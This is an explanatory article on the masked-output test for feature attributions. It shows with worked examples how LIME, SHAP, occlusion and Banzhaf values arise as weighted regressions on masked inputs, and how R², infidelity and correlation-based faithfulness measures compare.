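# Testing whether a feature attribution can predict a model's output on masked inputs

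## What is the masked-output test, and how is it scored?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A feature is a unit of the input that a person can keep or hide, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch or a column in a table of patient records. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The attribution lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether the model relied on sensible symptoms.

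Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, in a study cited in Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically.

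Agreement with human judgement doesn't show which attribution method is right. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) points out that an image classifier may detect cows by the grass around them. An attribution that highlights the grass is then correct, even though a human annotator would have marked the cow. For this reason, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find agreeable, from faithful ones, which pick out what the model relied on.

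The masked-output test is one way to measure faithfulness. A tester hides random sets of features, runs the model on what remains, and checks whether the added-up attribution scores predict the outputs. If the scores do well, a doctor could subtract the score for "headache" from the model's output to estimate what the model would output without it.

### The model, the masks and the additive summary

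The test applies to one model and one input with d features. A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to hide, so there are 2^d masks. The review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), has six words and therefore 64 masks. An article of 98 sentences, with each sentence as a feature, has about 3 × 10^29.

Most models cannot process an input with missing parts, so the removal rule specifies what stands in for a hidden feature. Kang and colleagues replace the hidden word with a placeholder token. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing a language model's answer back to its source documents, deletes the hidden sentences instead. For images, a grey patch is common. Another option is to fill the gap with values from the data and average the model's output over them. The choice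 of rule can change the conclusion about an attribution, so each test result applies only to the removal rule used.

The value function v(S) is the model's output, as a single number, when only the features in the set S remain. For a classifier, the number is usually the probability of one class or its logit, a rescaled probability that has no upper or lower limit. In the review sentence, hiding "never" turns the model's sentiment score from positive to negative. A language model produces text, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold the original answer fixed and compute how probable it is when parts of the source text are missing. Once the input, the removal rule and the output are fixed, v is a table with 2^d rows, one for each possible S. The test needs nothing else from the model, so it works on any model that the tester can run, including one whose internals are secret.

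An attribution supplies d scores. Add a base value, and it becomes a prediction for every row of the table:

g(S) = base + the sum of the scores of the features in S

In an additive summary, hiding a feature only removes its score from the sum, so each feature has the same effect regardless of which other features are hidden.

Five methods cover most of the approaches used in practice. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) runs the model on many masked copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature its Shapley value, the feature's average effect on the output when features are added to the input in random order. Occlusion (also called leave-one-out) hides one feature at a time and scores it by the change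 in output. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains a separate network to pick the k features of each input that carry the most information about the model's output. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) also trains a selector network, but the number of features it picks can vary between inputs.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places LIME, SHAP, occlusion, L2X and INVASE in a family of 26 methods that simulate removing features. The first three return a score for each feature, which a tester can add up, while L2X and INVASE return a set of features, which has no scores to add.

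### Running the test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the attribution for the input with the method under test, and fix the base.
2. Draw new masks at random, independently of any masks that the method used.
3. Run the model on each masked input and record v(S).
4. For each mask, add up the base and the scores of the kept features to get g(S).
5. Compare the two columns of numbers with R².

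R² is the usual measure of fit from regression:

R² = 1 − (sum of (v(S) − g(S))²) / (sum of (v(S) − mean of v)²)

Both sums run over the test masks. The numerator is the squared error of the additive summary, and the denominator is the squared error of a baseline that predicts the average output for every mask. R² is 1 for a perfect summary, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse, with no lower limit. Because of the division, an R² of 0.8 means that the summary accounts for 80% of the variation in the model's outputs, whether those outputs are in the hundreds or between 0 and 1. The division also makes R² sensitive to small errors when masking barely changes the output, because the denominator is then small.

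Kang and colleagues define R² over all 2^d masks of an input with d features, estimate it with 10,000 random masks per input, and average over inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up method, uses 1,000 test masks per input. Samples of that size are enough even for long inputs, because the precision of an average depends on the number of masks sampled and hardly at all on how many exist. *ProxySPEX* also varies how many masks each method may use to compute its scores, from 2 to 8 times d·log₂(d), which shows how accurate each method is for a given number of model runs. For a text of 100 words, that range is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

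The second step, testing the scores on new masks, is important but easy to skip. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the language model Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using 98 sentences of source text. Their method fits its scores to only 32 masked runs. With 98 scores and a base to adjust, an unrestricted linear fit could match all 32 outputs exactly and still predict poorly on new masks. They guard against this with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most scores to zero, and they measure prediction error on masks that the fit did not include. The scores predict well in this example. Two sentences account for nearly all of the answer, and the plot of predicted against real outputs falls into four clusters, depending on whether both sentences are present, only the first, only the second, or neither. The effect of removing both is about the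 sum of the effects of removing each alone, which is the behaviour an additive summary can express.

Language often doesn't work this way. Suppose a sentiment model outputs positive numbers for favourable text. Given the phrase "not good", it outputs 0 when both words are hidden, 0 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and −2 for the whole phrase. Suppose also that an attribution scores "not" at −2 and "good" at 0, with a base of 1.

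| Words kept | Real output v(S) | Predicted output g(S) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| "not good" | −2 | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 4. The real outputs have a mean of 0, so their squared distances from the mean are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 8. R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

The scores are wrong here because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present. "Not" has no effect by itself but lowers the output by 4 when "good" is present. Its score of −2 is the average of those two effects and matches neither. "Good" raises the output by 2 by itself but lowers it by 2 after "not", and its score of 0 is again the average. This is called an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of a group of features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

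R² depends on the base as well as the scores, so an R² reported without its base is incomplete. Many tools print only the scores, and the base is then commonly set to the output with everything hidden, which is 0 here. With that base and the same two scores, the predictions become 0, −2, 0 and −2. Two are exactly right and the other two are off by 2, so the squared errors add up to 8 and R² drops from 0.5 to 0.

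An R² is also incomplete without its mask distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the tester draws the masks. The formula of Kang and colleagues counts every mask equally, which is the same as tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each feature. For an input of 100 words, almost every mask drawn this way keeps between 35 and 65 of them, so the R² mostly measures how well the scores predict the model's output when about half the words are hidden. Masks that hide just two or three words almost never occur, even though a reader who wonders what the model would do without a certain phrase is asking about such a mask. LIME first picks at random how many features to keep, so it draws nearly full and nearly empty inputs far more often. A set of scores can predict the output well under one of these distributions and badly under the other.

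### Infidelity and the correlation scores

Several published measures share the basic comparison between added-up scores and real outputs, but leave out part of what R² covers.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start from an older requirement known as completeness. It says that all the scores together should equal the output on the full input minus the output on some baseline input, for example a black image. That is a single equation. Ancona and colleagues extended the requirement to parts of the input: for any set of features, the scores in the set should add up to the drop in output when those features go to the baseline. They measured how closely a method came to this with a correlation. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a mean squared error and called the result infidelity:

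infidelity = average of (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here f is the model, x the input, Φ the list of scores, and I a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. I·Φ multiplies each score by the change to its feature and adds up the products. If the change hides a set of features, and the scores already include the size of the hidden values, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the sum of the hidden features' scores and the actual drop in output from the full input, averaged over the masks.

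Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect. As Yeh and colleagues point out, infidelity concerns changes from the full input, not the outputs themselves. It therefore doesn't test the summary's base and, in effect, forces the summary to be exact on the full input. For "not good", the score of −2 for "not" predicts that the output will rise by 2 when that word is hidden, but it rises by 4, from −2 to 2. The score for "good" predicts no change when that word is hidden, but the output rises from −2 to 0. Hiding both words, or neither, gives no error. The average squared error over the four masks is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. How large an error this is depends on the scale of the outputs, because infidelity does not divide by their variance. Doubling the model's outputs and all the scores quadruples infidelity but leaves R² unchanged. Infidelity can therefore rank methods on one input but is awkward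 for comparing inputs or models.

The definition is broader than masking, since the change I may include random noise, several baselines, or square patches. Yeh and colleagues argue for square patches on images because removing scattered single pixels destroys little information when their neighbours remain.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, returned to a correlation. Their faithfulness score takes random sets of features of one fixed size, moves each set to a baseline value, and correlates the sum of the set's attribution scores with the drop in output. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so the measure does not test whether the scores are the right size. Because all the sets are the same size, adding a constant to every score also leaves the correlation unchanged. With sets of five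 features, for example, adding 3 to every score adds 15 to every sum. Two attributions can therefore have the same faithfulness score even if one has mostly positive scores and the other mostly negative ones. Bhatt and colleagues caution that the estimate may be inaccurate because it covers only a sample of the possible sets.

The linear datamodeling score goes one step further and measures only how well the attribution ranks the masks. Park and colleagues devised it to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to source texts. They draw random masks, add up the scores of the sentences each mask keeps, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the original answer. Spearman's correlation replaces each number with its rank before correlating. A perfect score means that the attribution ranks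 all the tested masks correctly by the answer's probability, though its scores may still not predict the probability itself. One practical advantage is that the result is the same for probabilities and logits, because converting one into the other preserves the order, whereas R² can differ a good deal between the two.

In the "not good" example, the ordinary and rank correlations over the four masks are both about 0.71 whether the base is 1 or 0, but R² is 0.5 with a base of 1 and 0 with a base of 0. A correlation is enough for a user who only needs to know which omissions would do the most damage, but a user who plans to do arithmetic with the scores needs a measure of squared error.

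### Tests of a ranking or of a chosen set

Some other tests are also called faithfulness tests but don't add up scores. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two of the best known, the deletion and insertion tests, for image classifiers. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels from the highest score down and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A steep fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts as good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

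Even these simple tests need a rule for what replaces removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant colour but start insertion from a blurred image. They explain that a classifier may misclassify an oval region inserted on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blur is unsuitable for deletion because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

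Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, so scores of 10, 2 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 3, 2 and 1. With 20 features, a deletion curve also covers only 21 of more than a million possible masks. Those masks are nested, so none of them removes the second-ranked feature while keeping the first. An attribution may do very well on these tests because it ranks a few decisive features first, even if the sizes of its scores are useless for prediction.

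These tests are still popular, however. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, say that the area under the two curves is often used to measure the quality of heat maps, and they train a method to optimise it directly. Their derivation links the insertion curve to the problem of choosing the best k features, which fairly describes what the curve measures.

Other tests check a single point instead of a curve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k highest-scoring sentences and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Occlusion scores each sentence by that same fall when it is removed alone, so no method can beat it at k = 1. This result doesn't show how well occlusion predicts the output when a mask hides half the text.

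DeYoung and colleagues start from a chosen set, which they call a rationale: a snippet of text that supports the model's output. They propose two measures, and both fit the notation above. If N is the full set of features and R the rationale:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

with v as the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full text. Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction loses support when the rationale goes. Sufficiency is, confusingly, better when it is low, because a small difference means that the rationale alone yields almost the original prediction. In the "not good" example the model's verdict is negative, so support for the verdict is the output with its sign reversed: 2 for the full phrase, −2 for "good" and 0 for "not". With "not" as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 2 − (−2) = 4 and sufficiency is 2 − 0 = 2. The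 word is indispensable to the verdict and does not produce it alone.

Each measure compares only two rows of the table, so a rationale can do well on both measures while the model's behaviour on all other masks remains unknown. But the measures also apply to explanations that have no scores, such as those from L2X and INVASE. DeYoung and colleagues describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

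### Where the idea came from

The comparison at the heart of the test is older than the name, and was part of LIME from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations in terms that people understand, so they described each input by a list of ones and zeros: this word is present, that one absent. They then looked for a simple model g, a surrogate, that imitates the real model f on such lists. For a linear surrogate, LIME minimises

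sum over sampled masks of (closeness of the mask to the full input) × (f − g)²

under a limit on how many features may have a non-zero score. The sum is a weighted version of the numerator of R².

Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled masks and showing the estimate to the user. This is nearly the masked-output test, but two differences make the explanation look more faithful. The estimate reuses the masks the surrogate was fitted on, and it can give more weight to masks near the full input, where a linear surrogate fits most easily.

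Lundberg and Lee then made the comparison possible for methods other than LIME. They proposed viewing any explanation of a prediction as itself a model, and defined additive feature attribution methods as those whose explanation model has the form "base plus scores of the features present". Six existing methods fit the definition, including LIME and several derived in quite different ways, such as by passing contributions backwards through a neural network. A tester can therefore treat such an attribution as a model of the masked outputs and grade it like any regression, however its scores were computed.

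Lundberg and Lee justified Shapley values by three conditions that scores should meet, rather than by ranking methods on their error on random masks. The first, local accuracy, requires the base and all the scores to add up to the model's output on the full input, so it concerns only one of the 2^d masks. The other two cover absent features and how scores respond when a model changes. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces the same values with a particular choice of weights on the masks.

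## Why are LIME, SHAP and occlusion all regressions on masked inputs?

Lundberg and Lee's discovery that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values is one case of a wider pattern. Covert and colleagues showed that occlusion scores and Banzhaf values come out of the same regression, and that only the weights on the masks need to change. The shared problem is to choose a base and d scores that minimise

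sum over masks S of weight(S) × (g(S) − v(S))² + penalty

As before, v(S) is the model's real output and g(S) is the base plus the scores of the kept features. The weight sets how much an error on each mask matters. The optional penalty grows with the size or number of the non-zero scores.

If the weights are finite, dividing them by their total gives each mask a probability. Without a penalty, the regression then minimizes the squared error in the numerator of R², and the denominator doesn't depend on the scores. The regression therefore finds the additive summary with the highest possible R² in the masked-output test when masks are drawn with those probabilities.

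Game theorists had studied the problem decades earlier, with players in place of features and a coalition's payoff in place of the model's output. Covert and colleagues draw on that work for two of the cases below.

### Occlusion: masks that hide at most one feature

Give weight 1 to the full input and to each of the d masks that hide exactly one feature, and weight 0 to all the others. The regression now has d + 1 errors to reduce and d + 1 numbers to adjust (the base and the scores), so it can bring every error to zero. With N as the full set of features, that means

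g(N) = v(N)

g(N without i) = v(N without i), for every feature i

Subtract the second line from the first. The two values of g differ only by the score of i, so

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This is the occlusion score. The base follows from the first line and equals v(N) minus the sum of all the scores. No other base and scores give zero error, so the solution is unique.

In the earlier "not good" example, hiding "not" moves the output from −2 to 2, so "not" scores −4. Hiding "good" moves it from −2 to 0, so "good" scores −2. The base is −2 + 6 = 4. The summary is exact on the three masks with nonzero weight, but it predicts 4 for the empty input, where the real output is 0. The total squared error over all four masks is 16, so R² is 1 − 16/8 = −1.

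If the regression instead puts weight only on masks that keep at most one feature, it scores each feature by v(i alone) − v(nothing), the change in output when that feature is added to an empty input.

### Banzhaf values: equal weights

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's effect over every set of the other features:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × sum over sets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

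Covert and colleagues credit Hammer and Holzman (1992) with the result that equal weights on all masks lead to these values. At the minimum, the derivatives of the squared error with respect to the base and the score of i are both zero. The first condition means that the errors g(S) − v(S) add up to zero over all masks. The second means that they add up to zero over the masks that keep i, because the score of i enters g(S) only if S contains i. The errors therefore also add up to zero over the masks that hide i.

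So g and v have the same average over the masks that keep i, and the same average over the masks that hide i. Each mask that keeps i can be paired with the mask that differs only by hiding i, and within every pair g changes by exactly the score of i. The difference between the two averages of g is therefore that score. The difference between the two averages of v is the Banzhaf value of i, so the score equals the Banzhaf value.

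The base is the average output over all masks minus half the sum of the scores. For "not good", this gives scores of −2 and 0 with a base of 1. These values gave an R² of 0.5 earlier, which is the highest any additive summary can reach on those four masks.

RISE, the heat-map method of Petsiuk and colleagues, is a close relative. It scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep the feature, and ignores the masks that hide it. If each feature stays with probability 1/2, as in their experiments, the average over all masks lies midway between the average with the feature and the average without it. A RISE score is then the overall average output plus half the Banzhaf value. The ranking of the features is the same, but the scores are unsuitable for adding up: a patch that has no effect at all gets a score equal to the average output. (This ignores a step in which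 RISE enlarges coarse masks, which leaves some pixels partly hidden.)

### Shapley values: most weight on nearly full and nearly empty masks

The Shapley value also averages a feature's effects, but it gives every size of set the same say:

Shapley value of i = (1/d) × sum over sets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The weights that lead to it are

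weight(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

Covert and colleagues trace this result to both Charnes and colleagues (1988) and Lundberg and Lee. The denominator of the weight is zero for the empty and full masks, so their weights are infinite and the regression must fit both exactly. The base then equals v(nothing), and the scores add up to v(N) − v(nothing). Lundberg and Lee point out that software can avoid infinite weights by using these two equations to eliminate two unknowns.

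Since the base and the total are fixed, the only freedom left is to raise one score and lower another by the same amount. Take two features, i and j. Such a trade changes g only on masks that keep exactly one of them. These masks come in pairs: some set S of other features together with i, and the same S together with j. At the minimum the trade cannot reduce the error, and setting the derivative to zero gives

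score of i − score of j = weighted average over S of [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

With the weights above, each size of S from 0 to d − 2 counts equally in this average. The difference between two features' Shapley values is the same average, so any two features differ by the same amount in the regression's scores as in their Shapley values. The scores and the Shapley values also have the same total, so they are identical.

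These weights are very unequal for long inputs. With 100 features, masks that keep or hide exactly one feature carry about a fifth of the finite weight. Nearly all masks keep between 35 and 65 features, but together these carry only about an eighth.

Lundberg and Lee compute Shapley values by running this regression on a sample of masks, a method they call Kernel SHAP. They tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For a given number of model runs, it was more accurate than estimating each value separately by adding features in random orders. The regression uses every run to help estimate all the values at once.

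### The three regressions on one model

The Shapley and Banzhaf values always coincide for two features, so the "not good" example can't be used to distinguish them. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives a better example, a simple image model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape crosses three image patches, and hiding any of them breaks it. The model then outputs 1 when all three patches are present and 0 for the other seven masks.

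Occlusion gives each patch a score of 1, because hiding any one of them takes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value is 1/3, since each patch is added last in a third of the orders. The Banzhaf value is 1/4 because adding a patch changes the output only if both of the others are present, which is true in one of the four combinations of those two patches.

| Scores | Base | Score per patch | Predictions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches kept | R² on all 8 masks | R² on the 4 masks that hide at most one patch |
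|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | −7 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Banzhaf | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The real outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Occlusion predicts the outputs perfectly on the masks it was fitted to but very badly on the rest. The Banzhaf summary necessarily has the highest R² across all eight masks, but it predicts only 0.5 for the actual image. The Shapley summary must match the outputs for both the full and the empty image, so its predictions lie on a straight line between those two points and are wrong for every mask in between. This makes its R² negative in both columns, though it is still the best of the summaries that are exact at both ends.

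### Where LIME falls between them

In LIME, the user chooses the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked copy and the original, and σ is the kernel's width. A narrower kernel puts more of the weight on copies close to the original.

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what this means for LIME's standard image software. The weight there depends only on t, the fraction of patches hidden:

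weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × width²))

At the default width of 0.25, a mask that hides 10% of the patches has a weight of 0.98, one that hides 50% has a weight of 0.50, and one that hides 90% has a weight of 0.02. These weights appear to strongly favor nearly complete images.

But the masks that enter the regression matter as much as their weights. Unlike the sampler in the original paper, the image software hides each patch with probability one half, and an image typically has about 100 patches. Almost every mask therefore hides about half of the patches and has a weight between 0.26 and 0.74, and a default run of 1,000 masks will practically never include one that hides fewer than 20. With these settings, the regression is fitted to half-hidden images, even though the L in LIME stands for "local", and it is much closer to Banzhaf's equal weights than to occlusion.

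If the kernel widens without limit, all the weights approach 1. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, with enough samples, the score of a patch then becomes

2 × (average output when the patch is kept − average output overall)

which is the Banzhaf value. Their experiments with the shape detector fit this well. They ran LIME five times on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks each time. When the shape crossed p patches, each patch got a score of about 1/2^(p−1), as the Banzhaf formula predicts.

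As the kernel narrows, the weight on masks that hide two or more features vanishes relative to the weight on masks that hide one. The occlusion summary has no error on the full input or on any mask that hides one feature, so any other summary eventually has a larger weighted error. If the regression has no penalty and includes every mask, its scores therefore approach the occlusion scores.

A sampler that decides whether to mask each feature by coin toss can't reach this limit in practice, because it would need far too many draws to find the masks with significant weight. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee of a stable result requires a number of samples that grows with d⁷ × e^(4/width²), and halving the default width raises the exponent from 64 to 256. The bound is clearly loose, since 1,000 masks were enough in their experiment, but they acknowledge that it gives poor control for narrow kernels.

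A separate problem comes from the ridge penalty, the sum of the squared scores, which the image software adds to the error. At the default settings, the errors on 1,000 masks outweigh the penalty. As the kernel narrows, the weighted errors shrink but the penalty does not, so the scores move towards zero and never reach the occlusion scores. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that a formula derived for wide kernels became unreliable for narrow ones, and named the penalty as a possible contributor.

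Ribeiro and colleagues' original version of LIME has a stricter penalty, which allows at most K features to have a non-zero score. They first select K features with the lasso and then fit the scores of those features by least squares. They limited the number of scores to keep the explanation readable, as nobody can take in hundreds of them. The result can be no better than the best summary with K scores. Over the full set of masks, it can't be more accurate than the unrestricted regression, although it may predict new masks better when the number of model runs is small.

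Lundberg and Lee correctly object that LIME's kernel and penalty are heuristic choices that do not recover the Shapley values. This matters only to a user who has a reason to want Shapley's weights.

### The same result for infidelity

Yeh and colleagues arrived at a similar conclusion by asking which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity. Infidelity is also an average squared error, so its minimum has the usual least-squares form (Φ is again the list of scores, and I the random change to the input x):

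best Φ = (average of I·Iᵀ)⁻¹ × average of [I × (f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is a regression of output drops on input changes, with no base to fit. The formula applies when the matrix in the first factor has an inverse, which requires changes in enough different directions. Different distributions of I turn out to produce different familiar explanations:

- Removing one feature at a time gives occlusion.
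- Removing random sets of features, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights, gives Shapley values.
- Changing one feature by a vanishingly small amount gives the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature.
- Moving the whole input to a baseline in one step gives any explanation that satisfies completeness.

For occlusion, Shapley values and completeness, the best Φ is a score per unit of change, and multiplying it by the size of the change gives the familiar score.

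The last case shows that being optimal for some perturbation can mean little. With only one change to predict, infidelity is zero for any scores with the right total, however that total is divided among the features. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, has zero infidelity here, but so does a list that assigns the whole total to one arbitrary pixel.

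Yeh and colleagues also used the formula to build new explanations, including one that minimises infidelity when random square patches are removed. When tested with square patches on MNIST images of handwritten digits, it had an infidelity of 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP, 1.78 for integrated gradients and 2.42 for gradients. Yeh and colleagues had fitted it to the kind of perturbation used in the test, so the size of its lead is more informative than its rank. On these images, the mismatch between the masks SHAP was fitted to and those used in the test made its error more than twice that of the best available scores.

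### No explanation is best everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended this view to methods that never hide a feature. In their framework, a user chooses a class of simple models, a distribution of altered copies of the input (the neighbourhood) and a measure of error. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average error over the neighbourhood. The error measure must be zero only when the simple model and the real one agree on every altered copy.

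Eight methods fit the framework, and all of them use linear models as the simple class. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use masks and squared error. For occlusion, Han and colleagues select one feature at random and fit its score to the drop in output, which gives the same scores as the regression above. The other five methods use continuous changes. For example, SmoothGrad and C-LIME add random noise to the input, and integrated gradients shrinks the whole input by a random factor. Han and colleagues conclude that methods disagree about the same prediction because they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods with different measures of error.

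Their no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the class G can achieve against the real model f:

d(f, G) = minimum over g in G of (maximum over inputs of the error between f and g)

No matter how small an explanation's largest error is in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G).

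The proof starts from the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d(f, G), because no member of the class has a smaller worst-case error. The new neighbourhood consists of random points on the line between the original input and that worst input. For masks, it can simply be any mask distribution that includes the worst mask.

In the three-patch example, every additive summary has an error of at least 1/3 on some mask. The occlusion summary is exact on four of the masks but off by 2 on the empty image.

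The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It allows an opponent to pick the neighbourhood after seeing the explanation, and it concerns the largest error, which may occur on a single mask that no user cares about. It doesn't imply that LIME, SHAP and occlusion differ much on masks of practical interest. If the real model belongs to the simple class, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem implies nothing. It does rule out claiming that one method is the most faithful without specifying the inputs.

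### When the real model is itself linear

Han and colleagues base their advice for choosing a method on that special case. They argue that if the real model belongs to the simple class, a good method should be able to recover it exactly for some setting of its noise, a property they call model recovery.

For continuous data and a linear model with weights w, methods that add continuous noise recover w. Methods based on masks return each weight multiplied by its feature's value, because hiding a feature (setting it to zero) removes that product from the output. Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, gradients or C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for features that are naturally on or off. They also give an example in which masking can't reveal that the features matter. The model adds up sine waves, and each wave is zero at its feature's actual value,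 so the output is zero for every mask.

This advice depends on what the scores are for. The weight w measures the effect of a one-unit rise in a patient's blood pressure. The product measures the effect of a missing blood pressure reading, which is what a masked-output test checks. By that test, the mask methods do recover an additive model. If v is exactly a base plus separate effects, the base and effects fit every mask with no error, so the occlusion, Banzhaf and Shapley regressions all return them.

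### The experiments on health and credit data

Han and colleagues tested their theory on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 records, and the task is to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, such as vaccination rates and health spending. The HELOC dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, and the task is to predict from 24 features whether the applicant kept up with payments. For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained 100 predictions per model.

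The first experiment compared seven methods from a standard software library with versions built from the paper's framework. Each library method was closest to its counterpart. The explanations also fell into two groups: SmoothGrad and gradients formed one, and LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input formed the other. The second experiment applied the methods to the linear and logistic models, whose true weights were known. SmoothGrad and gradients recovered the weights, while the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the theory predicts.

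The third experiment illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. For each explanation, Han and colleagues altered the k features with the lowest scores and measured how much the prediction changed. A small change meant the explanation had correctly identified unimportant features. When they replaced the features with zero, the group containing LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and gradients did best. Tests on the highest-scoring features agreed with these results on both datasets.

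This is good evidence that the type of perturbation in a test can determine which method scores best. It is less useful for choosing between LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which ended up in the same group every time. One likely reason is that the models were close to linear. On the WHO data, the networks had test errors of 8.1 to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, against 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ for plain linear regression, and on HELOC they were right 75% of the time, against 74% for logistic regression. For a nearly additive model, all the mask regressions give nearly the same answer. The third experiment also uses only the ranking of the features, so it does not check whether the scores add up to the right predictions.

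### Choosing a method by choosing masks

Each of these methods, when computed exactly and without a penalty, gives the best additive fit under its own mask distribution. For Shapley values, the fit must also be exact on the full and the empty input. An R² that weights all masks equally will therefore always favour exact Banzhaf values with their own base, and a test that hides one feature at a time will always favour occlusion.

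A user who knows which masks matter can fit the regression to those masks directly instead of using LIME, SHAP or occlusion. For instance, a doctor who wants to know what a model would output without one or two of the recorded symptoms could put all the weight on masks that hide one or two. Lundberg and Lee instead started with fairness conditions and derived the weights from them.

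## What do fairness axioms guarantee, and what do they leave out?

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. He wrote down a few rules that a fair division should follow and proved that only one division, now called the Shapley value, follows them all. None of the rules concerns how well a player's share predicts the winnings of a smaller group. Methods such as SHAP apply the Shapley value to features.

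### The axioms

These rules are the fairness axioms. With N as the full set of features, they are:

- Efficiency: the scores share out the whole difference between the output on the full input and the output with everything hidden. In symbols, sum of all scores = v(N) − v(nothing).
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect everywhere get the same score. If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither, then score of i = score of j.
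- Dummy: a feature that never has an effect gets zero. If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then score of i = 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. In symbols, score of i in (v + w) = score of i in v + score of i in w.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof that only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. The proof starts with a simple model that outputs a number c if the mask keeps every feature in a set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T have no effect, so the dummy axiom gives them scores of 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes each score c/|T|. Any model's outputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of the outputs of such simple models plus a constant, which affects no score. By additivity, each feature's score in the full model is the sum of its scores in the simple models,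 so the axioms determine the scores for every model.

In the earlier "not good" example, the table of outputs is the sum of the outputs of two simpler models. The first outputs 2 whenever "good" is present, and the second outputs −4 whenever both words are present. "Good" gets 2 from the first model and half of −4 from the second, for a score of 0. "Not" gets only its half of −4, so its score is −2.

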